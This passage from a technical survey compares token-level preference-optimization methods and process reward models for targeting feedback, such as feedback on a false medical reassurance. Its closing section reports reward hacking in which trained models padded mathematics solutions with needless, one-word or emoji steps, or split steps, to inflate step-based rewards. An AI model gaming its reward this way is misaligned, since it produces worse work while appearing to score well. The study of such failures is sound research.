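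Pal and colleagues (2024) proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a loss term to counteract any fall in the probability of the preferred response. Razin and colleagues group it with several methods that combine DPO with ordinary imitation of the preferred response. In the example above, once "Yes" has reached 51%, an imitation step of size 1 on "No" moves the hidden state back by 0.94, nearly undoing the damage. In the ibuprofen pair, a term of this kind can also protect the probability of the shared opening, which plain DPO does not constrain.

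Adding an imitation term makes the feedback less local, because the model learns to imitate the whole preferred answer, including any flaws the trainer overlooked. In the refusal experiment, it also worked less well than removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores. But removing those pairs is awkward for anyone who wants to use minimal pairs, which are chosen because their answers are so similar.

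### A limit on drift at each token

Token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO) leaves the token rewards as they are and adds a limit on how far the model may drift at each position. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the drift over a response by summing the KL divergence at every position:

$$D(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

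This is the forward form of the divergence, which grows most when the model has abandoned words that the reference model considered likely. It covers the whole vocabulary at each position and not only the word in the text. The better of their two losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big) - \alpha\beta\,\big(D(y_l) - \text{sg}[D(y_w)]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

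where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the limit. The marker sg means that the drift on the preferred response counts towards the value of the loss but sends back no gradient. In effect the model pays for drifting on the rejected response. Zeng and colleagues chose this design because they had seen DPO drift much faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones, and they wanted to keep the model's output varied.

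This design is useful for minimal pairs. Over the shared opening, the two drift terms have equal values, but the gradient flows only through the dispreferred one. TDPO therefore keeps the model's predictions close to the reference model's over the opening. It does the same across the whole vocabulary at the edit, where probability can shift to unwanted words.

The first results for TDPO came in 2024, when Zeng and colleagues used it to train a model of 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The model scored 67.3% for agreement with the preferred answers, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Its answers were also more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2.

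### Weights for single tokens

Two other methods multiply each token's term by a weight, so the difference inside the loss becomes

$$\beta \sum_{t} w_t\, d(y_{w,t}) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t} w'_t\, d(y_{l,t})$$

with weights $w_t$ for the preferred response and $w'_t$ for the rejected one. Standard DPO sets them all to 1.

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) computes token weights from two auxiliary models, $\pi^+$, which favours good responses, and $\pi^-$, which favours bad ones. A token's score $g_t$ is the logarithm of $\pi^+(y_t)/\pi^-(y_t)$, limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. Tokens in the preferred response are weighted by $e^{g_t}$, so each counts for 0.61 to 4.48 times its normal amount. Tokens in the rejected response are weighted by $e^{-g_t}$, which ranges from 0.22 to 1.65. The loss also includes a weighted version of TDPO's drift term, which made little difference to the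 results.

They tried three ways of making the auxiliary models. Instructing one model to be harmless and then harmful gave poor weights on existing datasets. Fine-tuning one copy on preferred responses and another on rejected ones worked better. Running DPO twice, with the labels swapped the second time, worked best.

In these results, also from 2024, an automatic classifier judged 96.7% of LLaMA2-7B's responses to harmful requests safe after training on safety preferences, compared with 74.4% under DPO. The model's helpfulness score barely changed. With equal weights the safety figure fell back to 74.9%, so the gain came from the estimated weights. Random weights reduced it to 21%, far below DPO's.

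Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, take the scores from DPO's implicit rewards. They train a model with DPO and compute its reward $\hat r_t$ for every token in the data. They then train again from the start, weighting each token by $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in preferred responses and $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in rejected ones. With Llama3-8B-Instruct and one set of preference labels, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 30.4% to 34.3%. With other labels, the same model did slightly worse than DPO on the MT-Bench benchmark (45.0% compared with 46.3%).

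The difference was larger when training continued until the loss stopped falling. The DPO model's Arena-Hard win rate fell to 17.9%, below the 21.4% it had before preference training, while TGDPO's stayed at 34.3%. TGDPO also did about equally well with rewards from a good DPO model and from a clearly worse one. This makes the method practical, but also suggests that the gain may not depend on scoring each token correctly.

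Both methods use positive weights, which can change how strongly training raises or lowers a token's probability but can't turn an increase into a decrease. If the preferred answer contains a false promise, a small weight only weakens the training that makes the promise more likely. A trainer who marks the promise as wrong wants it to become less likely.

The weights also undo the cancellation in a minimal pair. A token in the shared opening has the same score in both responses but gets a different weight in each. TGDPO leaves a multiple of $2\alpha\hat r_t$, and TIS-DPO leaves a multiple of $e^{g_t} - e^{-g_t}$, which is 1.04 when the score is 0.5. At that score, the token would be pushed about as strongly as one in an ordinary DPO response, although the two responses do not differ there. Neither method was designed for minimal pairs, but a trainer who used token weights to make feedback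 on such a pair more precise would instead spread it to text that the feedback was not about.

### Training on selected tokens

Selective preference optimization (SePO) drops most tokens from the loss altogether. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), Yang, Liu and colleagues first train a small model with DPO, which they call the oracle, and score each token by how much more likely the oracle makes it than the oracle's own reference model does. They keep the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. The main model then trains on

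$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SePO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat u_w - \hat u_l)\big], \qquad \hat u = \frac{\gamma}{|K|}\sum_{t \in K} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $K$ is the set of selected tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. There is no reference model in this loss. The unselected tokens remain in the context, as they do under a loss mask.

In these 2024 experiments, SePO did at least as well as training on every token. LLaMA2-Chat-13B reached a win rate of 15.5% on Arena-Hard, compared with 13.5% under DPO. The oracle could be far smaller than the main model, but with too little data, its selections left the main model worse than before training. Selecting more of the rejected tokens often hurt the smallest model's performance, perhaps because many words in a rejected answer are fine and should not be penalized.

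SePO was less successful in mathematics and programming, where it beat the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning. But Wang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning on the most uncertain fifth of tokens succeeds in mathematics, which makes this explanation less convincing as a general rule. The two methods select different tokens, so SePO's weaker results may be due to which tokens it selects.

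One of their experiments is more directly relevant to unwanted spread. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on HH, whose responses are weaker than those the model could already write. DPO on all tokens lowered its Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. The model seems to have learned general weaknesses of the data along with the preferences when trained on every token, and selecting tokens seems to have prevented at least some of this.

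### One preference or many

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that TDPO and TIS-DPO are less token-level than their names suggest, because both still assume a single preference between two whole responses. Both methods add up the contributions of all the tokens and put the total through one logistic function. They differ mainly in how they distribute the signal over positions. The loss depends only on the total, so it doesn't require the model to make a good choice at any particular position. The same reasoning applies to TGDPO and SePO, which also use one total per response.

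Their alternative, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), assumes a separate preference at every position. It compares the first token of the preferred response with the first token of the rejected one, then the second with the second, and so on to the end of the shorter response. The simplest member of the family has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(d(y_{w,t}) - d(y_{l,t}) - b_t\big)\Big)\right]$$

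and the experiments used a variant with a different penalty curve. The correction $b_t$ is needed because the two tokens usually follow different text. If the preferred response is already in a better position before token $t$, the correction weakens the push, so that this one token does not get credit for everything before it. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the correction either with a small added network or from the KL divergence.

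DPO applies one weight to the whole pair of responses, so once the total margin between them is large, the updates shrink at every position, including those where the model still makes the wrong choice. TBPO weights each position separately, so a position keeps receiving updates until its own comparison is right.

But TBPO learns from the same labels as DPO, one per pair of responses. It replaces an assumption about totals with an assumption about positions, which can also be wrong. If the preferred answer contains the false promise, TBPO treats the words of the promise as better than whatever the rejected answer has in the same positions. In the one-word ibuprofen pair, the opening sensibly produces no gradient, because both the tokens and their contexts are identical. But if the edit adds a word, TBPO compares every later word with the wrong one, and may compare "ask" with "your". DPO avoids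 this problem because it sums over each response and doesn't need to match positions.

On Llama 3 8B, the two versions of TBPO averaged 70.4% and 70.5% over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 67.9% for TDPO, 66.8% for TIS-DPO and 66.2% for DPO. Without the correction, the average fell to 68.4%, so the correction accounted for about half of the gain over DPO. TBPO took about 1.5 times as long to train as DPO, and TIS-DPO took three times as long because of its auxiliary models. On Mistral 7B, the older methods hardly improved on DPO's 59.3%, with TIS-DPO averaging 59.7% and TDPO 58.4%, while TBPO reached at most 61.0%. The large gains reported in 2024 therefore did not appear on this broader set of tests.

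### What the benchmarks can show about dispositions

Most of the evidence for these methods consists of win rates on prompts much like those used in training. Zhu and colleagues trained on general requests from UltraFeedback and tested mainly on general requests from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. A higher win rate on these benchmarks means that the improvement extends to new prompts, which is the easiest of the five tests for a disposition. It doesn't show which behaviour improved, because the judge, usually another language model, gives one verdict on the whole answer.

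The safety results for TIS-DPO come closer to showing a general disposition, since refusing to help with harm is a recognisable tendency and the test requests came from different datasets than the training data. However, they were still the kind of request the model had trained on. A good control would be harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because a model that had only learned to react to alarming wording would wrongly refuse them. The steady helpfulness score makes blanket refusal unlikely but is too coarse to rule out milder over-refusal.

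Nguyen and colleagues ran the clearest test on a new kind of task. They trained models on UltraFeedback alone, then had them summarise 200 long Reddit posts. TBPO's summaries won most often against the summaries people had preferred, according to two judge models and after adjusting for length. They were also shorter than those of the other methods, and TBPO's answers to the HH dialogues were short as well. Brevity in both dialogue and summaries would be a fairly general change. It might come from the preferences in the data, or equally from the form of the loss, which leaves out everything past the end of the shorter response.

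The benchmark suite also included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. On Llama 3 8B, TBPO scored about 53% and DPO 48%. On Mistral 7B, TBPO scored 44%, TIS-DPO 46% and DPO 42%. Each of the Mistral figures has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the three methods is uncertain. The test is multiple choice, and a model that picks the true option can still overclaim when it writes freely.

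A direct experiment would train one model on pairs that differ only in an overclaim and another on whole-response preferences over the same answers, then check both for overclaims in other subjects and kinds of writing. Training on stepwise edits comes closer to this design, as does Mask-DPO, which uses factual correctness to decide which sentences the loss covers. Final-token preference optimization goes further and compares candidates for a single token.

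## Process reward models and whether step scores are needed

Most token-level forms of DPO infer their token scores from labels on whole responses. Process reward models (PRMs) learn from labels on individual steps, which is closer to having a trainer mark six words about ibuprofen. In mathematics, step labels have helped both to choose between finished solutions and to train the models that write them. It is less clear that collecting these labels is necessary, because under some conditions a learner can recover step scores from whole-response scores, and outside mathematics PRMs have so far shown little advantage over models that judge the whole response.

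### Where step labels come from

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues mainly chose wrong solutions for labelling that their current PRM rated highly, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

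Rollouts can replace human labellers. A model completes the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step's label depends on whether the completions reach the right answer. This method requires an answer that a program can check, which the ibuprofen question lacks. The label also measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, rather than whether the step is correct, because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

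The difference affects scores on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, if any. Its F1 score, out of 100, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list two PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on PRM800K scores 56.5, compared with 28.9 for the one trained on rollout labels.

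A language model can also do the labelling. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check every solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The vote matched their own labels on 89% of a 788-step sample, compared with 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on the votes scored 67.5 on ProcessBench. Giving the labelling model the right answers lowered this to 66.4, apparently because the model then approved flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that didn't.

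In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a PRM without right answers or written verdicts. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and record the probability that a language model assigns to that sign, scoring several solutions together. They then train the PRM to put the first minus sign where these probabilities are highest. The PRM scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on the four parts of ProcessBench, while the same language model scored between 26.6 and 49.8 when judging each solution separately.

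### From step labels to a score

A PRM reads the problem and the solution up to step $t$ and outputs $q_t$, the probability that step $t$ is correct. If the first wrong step is number $j$, training maximises

$$\log p(j) = \log(1 - q_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log q_t$$

For a flawless solution, the sum runs over all the steps and the first term disappears. The loss excludes steps after the first error, because it's often unclear what it would mean for them to be correct. Suppose the ibuprofen answer has an explanation, some advice and the false promise, and the PRM rates them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. It then gives the right labelling, in which only the promise is wrong, a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

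To choose between finished solutions, a developer needs a single score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, which gives 0.22 here. Other developers use the lowest step probability, 0.3. Multiplying tends to give longer solutions lower scores. If every step is rated 0.98, a 10-step solution scores 0.82 and a 50-step solution scores 0.36.

### A judge that worked on fresh exams

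In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tested PRMs on 500 competition problems, with up to 1,860 GPT-4 solutions to each. The solution that the PRM rated highest was correct 78.2% of the time. An outcome model, trained only on whether final answers were right, chose less well. Because the two models' training sets differed a great deal, Lightman and colleagues also trained small reward models on identical solutions, with their large PRM supplying the step labels. The models trained on step labels chose better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. This was true even when the outcome labels also came from the large PRM, which could reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Labels that showed where the error was were therefore more useful than labels that showed only that there was one.

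Another test used 234 questions from recent American exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. The PRM picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a simple majority vote among the answers. On the 60 chemistry questions in the set, the PRM was right 80.0% of the time and the outcome model 68.9%, a difference of about seven questions. The PRM's advantage therefore extended to chemistry, although it was trained on step labels from mathematics.

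This is evidence that the judge's skill transferred, but it doesn't show that feedback on steps changes how a model writes, because the model that wrote the solutions received no reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier used reinforcement learning to train models on grade-school mathematics, and found that step feedback and outcome feedback led to similar final accuracy.

### PRMs outside mathematics

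The case for step scores seems strongest in fields such as medicine. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, argues that a correct medical answer reached by flawed reasoning can still harm a patient, and therefore calls for rewards that evaluate the reasoning as well as the result. Developers have also built PRMs for images and for agents that act over many turns, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

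The broadest controlled comparison is less favourable to PRMs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, 2025) trained outcome models and PRMs under the same protocol and used them to pick answers in 14 fields, with further tests in law, medicine and graduate-level science. Each type had a discriminative version, which outputs only a score, and a generative version, which writes a critique first. The discriminative PRM showed its usual advantage over the discriminative outcome model in mathematics, but did no better across the wider set of fields. The generative outcome model was the most reliable, and the generative PRM was not competitive.

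Lee and colleagues trace the reversal to noisy labels and long solutions. Experts labelled the steps in mathematics, but a language model labelled them in the other fields. When Lee and colleagues added artificial noise to the mathematical labels, the discriminative PRM's performance fell sharply, while the generative outcome model's changed little. Harder questions also led to longer reasoning, in which a model often makes a mistake and then corrects it. A PRM that stops checking at the first mistake rejects such a solution even if the final answer is correct.

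These results are stronger evidence against automatic step labels than against step labels in general. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* agreed well on the correctness of single sentences, so a PRM trained on their marks might do much better than one trained on automatic labels. It's also unclear how well a PRM trained on mathematics could replace one trained on physicians' marks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this an open question in *FindTheFlaws*, which provides expert-marked errors in medicine, science, programming and other fields for testing it.

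### Recovering step scores from totals

Step labels would be unnecessary if a learner could work them out from whole-response scores. Suppose a trainer scores four ibuprofen answers that combine a good or poor explanation with an honest or false reassurance:

| Explanation | Reassurance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | honest | 8 |
| good | false | 6 |
| poor | honest | 5 |
| poor | false | 3 |

The trainer marked no sentence, but the totals show that the false reassurance costs two points and the poor explanation three. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that an answer has $H$ steps, that each step earns a reward depending on the current state $s$ and the action $a$, and that the total is the sum of these rewards. The learner sees only the totals $R$. It picks the step-reward function $\hat r$, from a class $\mathcal{R}$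 that includes the true one, that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat r(s_{i,h}, a_{i,h}) - R_i\Big)^2$$

over $n$ recorded answers. The learner then wants to use $\hat r$ to evaluate a new policy $\pi$, meaning a new way of choosing actions. That works only if the recorded answers cover what the new policy does. The theorem measures coverage by

$$C = \max_{h}\,\sup_{s,a}\, \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

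where $d$ is the probability of reaching a state at step $h$ and taking a given action there. If the new policy takes some action in half its answers and the data contain it in a tenth, $C$ is at least 5. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the policy's estimated average reward is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Standard methods that see step rewards also need data in proportion to $C$, so outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$. If $C$ stays the same, keeping the same guarantee for answers twice as long takes up to eight times as many answers. That is a large increase, but far smaller than if the requirement doubled with every added step.

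The proof shows that errors in $\hat r$ cannot go undetected by cancelling, with one step scored too high and a later one too low, at states that appear often in the data. In the theorem's setting, what happens after a state depends only on that state and not on how the answer got there, so different beginnings that lead to the same state are followed by the same range of endings. If the error on those beginnings varied much, so would the error on the totals, which would show up as a poor fit. The accuracy of $\hat r$ at these states carries over to a policy that mostly visits them.

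For language models, the size of $C$ depends on what counts as a "state". Suppose an answer has 10 steps with two options each, the options in the data were chosen at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the state is only the step number, the new policy takes the first option twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C$ is 2. If the state is all the text so far, as it is for a model writing tokens, the last state contains the whole answer. That exact answer appears in the data once in 1,024 attempts on average, so $C$ is 1,024, and it doubles with each further step. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in the token-level setting their condition essentially reduces to coverage of whole answers. The theorem still gives a reason to doubt that step labels are always necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that ordinary amounts of whole-response feedback will be enough.

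The theory also can't settle whether training produces a general disposition. If every recorded answer concerns ibuprofen, a reassurance about a software patch lies outside the data, so $C$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty, with or without step rewards. Any transfer to the software patch would have to come from the shared weights, which the theory leaves out.

The theorem also covers only answers collected in advance. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that generates its own data, as models do in reinforcement learning. They again find that totals suffice in many problems, with data requirements that grow as $H^3$. But they also construct a problem with only two steps in which learning from totals takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$, the number of dimensions of the reward function, while learning from step rewards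 takes roughly $d^2$.

### Why an advantage can serve as a step reward

A developer who can check final answers can also manufacture step rewards from rollouts. Jia and colleagues show that it matters which quantity the developer extracts. Take any policy $\mu$, good or bad. Its value $V^\mu(s)$ is the reward it can expect from state $s$ onwards, its Q-function $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect after taking action $a$ there, and its advantage is the difference, $A^\mu = Q^\mu - V^\mu$. For every other policy $\pi$,

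$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the average total reward. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, whichever policy collects the most advantage also earns the most reward. The advantages of even a poor policy therefore point to the best one.

The Q-function lacks this property because it counts expected rewards again at each step. Suppose a model can begin an answer with a safe opening or an ambitious one. The safe opening always leads to a reward of 0.6. The ambitious opening leads to a reward of 1 if the answer ends well and 0 if it ends badly. The policy $\mu$ chooses each opening half the time and finishes the ambitious one well 10% of the time.

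| Route | Q-values | Sum of Q-values | Advantages | Sum of advantages | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25, 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| ambitious, good ending | 0.1, 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.25, 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

Training on the Q-values instead of the advantages would favour the safe route over the better one. Rollout labels that estimate a step's chance of success are Q-values, so adding them up as rewards can teach the wrong policy. Subtracting the chance of success before the step turns each label into an advantage and avoids the problem. The token rewards that DPO learns at its optimum have the same form, a reward plus a change in value.

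The shared openings that Sullivan and Koller found in GRPO work similarly, because the average outcome of the answers that share an opening acts as a rollout estimate for that opening. These estimates require no labels, but they can be very noisy if only two or three answers share the opening.

### When outcome rewards teach step checking

The theory concerns what a learner could extract from outcomes, and in September 2026 Fan and colleagues reported a model that did learn to find wrong steps from outcome labels. The model reads a problem and a solution, reasons about the solution in writing, labels every step, and finally states whether the solution is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if that verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, though GRPO gives their tokens the same advantage as the rest of the output.

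This method raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2 using 3,200 labelled solutions. The best previously published PRM in the comparison had 72 billion parameters and scored 78.3. Outcome labels alone don't explain the result, because two older methods that also learn step scores from outcomes reached only 41.5 and 45.3 on a model of the same size, even with 197,000 solutions.

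Fan and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $E$ the model's internal representation before it starts writing. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid E) \;\ge\; \mathbb{H}(D \mid E) \;-\; h(P_{\text{err}}) \;-\; \mathbb{H}(D \mid Y, E)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the steps. The right side is the model's initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus a penalty that grows as its error rate $P_{\text{err}}$ rises to 50%, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the model knew every step label. Suppose the model considers two outcomes equally likely before the reasoning starts (1 bit), its final verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels nearly determine the outcome (0.10 bits remain). The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits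 about the steps.

The guarantee weakens if the model can guess the outcome from a shortcut, if training fails to make its verdicts accurate, or if the correctness of the steps doesn't determine the outcome. Fan and colleagues add that the model must be able to write out a faithful check. When they removed the written reasoning and kept only the labels, the gain on ProcessBench fell from 13.9 points to 0.7.

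In agent tasks, such as using tools to answer a customer, the outcome is less closely tied to individual steps. On these tasks, the same method was better at locating first errors by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case there is no wrong step to find. Span-level feedback has the same problem when a response omits a warning, because there are no words to mark.

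A correct answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning when models judge which of two responses people would prefer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares models' critiques with human ones and finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro combined a correct preference with a flawed critique 26% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so 44% of the time. In mathematics, right answers with flawed reasoning were very rare. A judge of medical advice could therefore earn its reward without learning to detect the false promise.

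Another weakness of the inequality is that it can hold even when the model cannot locate the error. A reasoning text that says only "this solution is wrong" contains information about the step labels, because it implies that at least one is negative. Something like this may have happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose outcome verdicts improved quickly while its step labels peaked early and then got worse.

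The task being rewarded also matters. Outcome training taught the non-reasoning version of Fan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model to check steps only when checking helped earn the reward. When they trained it to solve problems, its ProcessBench score went from 63.8 to 62.8, while training it to judge solutions raised the score to 77.7.

### What local credit added in ScalePRM

Rahman and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of local credit on a model that writes solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 solutions for each. Their PRM wrote a reason and a verdict for each step, then a final verdict $y$ on the solution, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The simplest reward uses only the final verdict:

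$$r = f\,y$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the solution has the required format and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns this reward into its usual uniform advantage, $\hat{A}$. The ground-truth baseline works the same way but sets $r$ to 1 when the final answer matches the known one.

"Selective advantage" keeps $\hat{A}$ only where the verdict on the step agrees with its sign:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{sel}}_t = \begin{cases} \hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} \ge 0 \text{ and the step is correct} \\ \hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} < 0 \text{ and the step is incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

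"Global step-reward" adds up the scores of the current step $k$ and all later ones, and mixes the sum with the uniform advantage:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{glob}}_t = 0.8\,\hat{A} + 0.2 \sum_{j=k}^{K} \frac{c_j/K - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $c_j$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, $K$ is the number of steps, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. A further variant leaves the advantage uniform but changes the reward to $f\,(0.4\,k_c/K + 0.6\,y)$, where $k_c$ is the number of correct steps. It did worst of the four, because the model learned to pad its solutions with trivial steps.

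The table applies the three advantage formulas to the ibuprofen answer, in which only the promise is wrong. It assumes an advantage of −1 if the final verdict rejects the answer and +1 if it accepts it, with $\mu_s = 0$ and $\sigma_s = 1/3$.

| Final verdict | Part of the answer | Uniform | Selective | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rejected | explanation | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| rejected | advice | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |
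| rejected | promise | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| accepted | explanation | +1 | +1 | +1.0 |
| accepted | advice | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| accepted | promise | +1 | 0 | +0.6 |

Selective advantage doesn't penalise good text in a rejected answer or reward the false promise in an accepted one, but it also never penalises the promise in an accepted answer. The positive token weights in TIS-DPO and TGDPO have the same limit. If most answers with the promise are otherwise good enough to be accepted, selective advantage would do little to remove it.

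Rahman and colleagues report these averages over MATH-500 and the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025:

| Source of the reward | How it reaches the tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PRM with written reasons | selective | 44.0% |
| PRM with written reasons | global | 41.2% |
| PRM with written reasons | uniform | 41.1% |
| Ground-truth answers | uniform | 38% |
| PRM without written reasons | uniform | 34.0% |
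| Outcome model | uniform | 33.5% |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | | 29.7% |

The best method beats training with ground-truth answers by six points, but local credit can explain only about half of that gain. The other half appears even when the PRM's final judgment is spread evenly over the solution, so it comes from judging the whole solution better. Having the PRM write out its reasons made a larger difference than either, about seven points, yet the version with reasons was slightly worse at finding errors on ProcessBench (65.7 compared with 67.5). Accuracy in locating errors is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a PRM will train another model.

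The remaining three-point gain is suggestive but fragile, because fewer than three extra solved problems could account for all of it. Each AIME exam has 30 problems, so solving one more raises the three-test average by 1.1 points. In similar experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues, the standard deviation across repeated runs with the same reward was mostly between 0.2 and 2.2 points on each benchmark. Global step-reward also uses local credit, but it gained nothing over the uniform version. If the gain is real, it probably comes from not penalizing sound steps in failed solutions and not rewarding bad steps in successful ones.

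Other recent results in mathematics also favor step scores, but by varying amounts. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small model scored 33.1% on grade-school problems before training, 53.8% after training with outcome rewards, and 63.7% with step rewards. But a mixture of 10% step reward and 90% outcome reward reached only 49.3%, less than outcome reward alone, so some of these differences may be noise. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three models with their unsupervised PRM, using a return that depends on the worst step. The models scored on average 4.1, 1.7 and 0.9 points higher than when trained by checking final answers. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raw step scores can reward fluent but wrong solutions, and gets better results by using them only to compare solutions with the same outcome. Selective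 advantage similarly lets the outcome limit the effect of a step score.

The ScalePRM comparison includes the control needed to test for dispositions, which is a second model trained with the same judge on whole-response scores. But every test was mathematical, so the gain shows only that local credit helped on new problems of a familiar kind. The gain could be larger for a habit such as overclaiming, because a false promise can hardly affect the score of an otherwise good answer. In mathematics, a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so outcome rewards already penalise it. However, step labels would probably be noisier in medicine than in mathematics, and Lee and colleagues found that noise can remove a PRM's advantage entirely.

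## Reward hacking at step and span boundaries

When reinforcement learning scores each step, the model can raise its reward by dividing the same reasoning differently, because it decides where its steps begin and end. A step usually ends wherever the model writes a blank line or a closing tag. The labellers for PRM800K, by contrast, marked solutions whose steps were already fixed.

Suppose a judge scores each sentence of the ibuprofen answer and finds the explanation and the advice correct and the promise wrong. If the reward is the share of correct sentences, the answer gets 2/3. Adding "Ibuprofen is a painkiller" and "Pharmacies sell it" raises the reward to 4/5 without removing the false promise. The two sentences also help if the reward is the sum of the scores. If the reward is the lowest score in the answer, they don't help, but the model can avoid the penalty by stopping before the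 promise, or even before the advice.

### Needless steps and split steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, recorded an early case of needless steps. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a reward that, apart from a penalty for drifting from the starting model, was

$$R = 5c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k$$

where $c$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $q_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, at most 1. Six needless steps scored at 0.9 therefore earned more than a right answer. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote "Understand pattern" (0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and many similar steps, and eventually steps of one word or an emoji. The PRM gave even these scores between 0.12 and 0.20, and the total reached 146.

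After one pass through the training data, the model solved 11.2% of the test problems, down from 24.9% before training. The same model trained on final answers alone solved 30.6%. The PRM's labels probably contributed to the failure, because steps were labelled correct if any of eight completions from that point reached the right answer, and a needless step seldom prevents that.

Splitting steps can raise the reward even when it depends on the share of correct steps rather than their number. The padding that Rahman and colleagues saw in ScalePRM exploited the reward $0.4\,k/n + 0.6\,y$, where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is the judge's final verdict. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one has $k/n = 0.75$. If the model splits each correct step into three, nine of the ten steps are correct and $k/n$ is 0.90. The reward rises by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, although the mathematics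 is no better.

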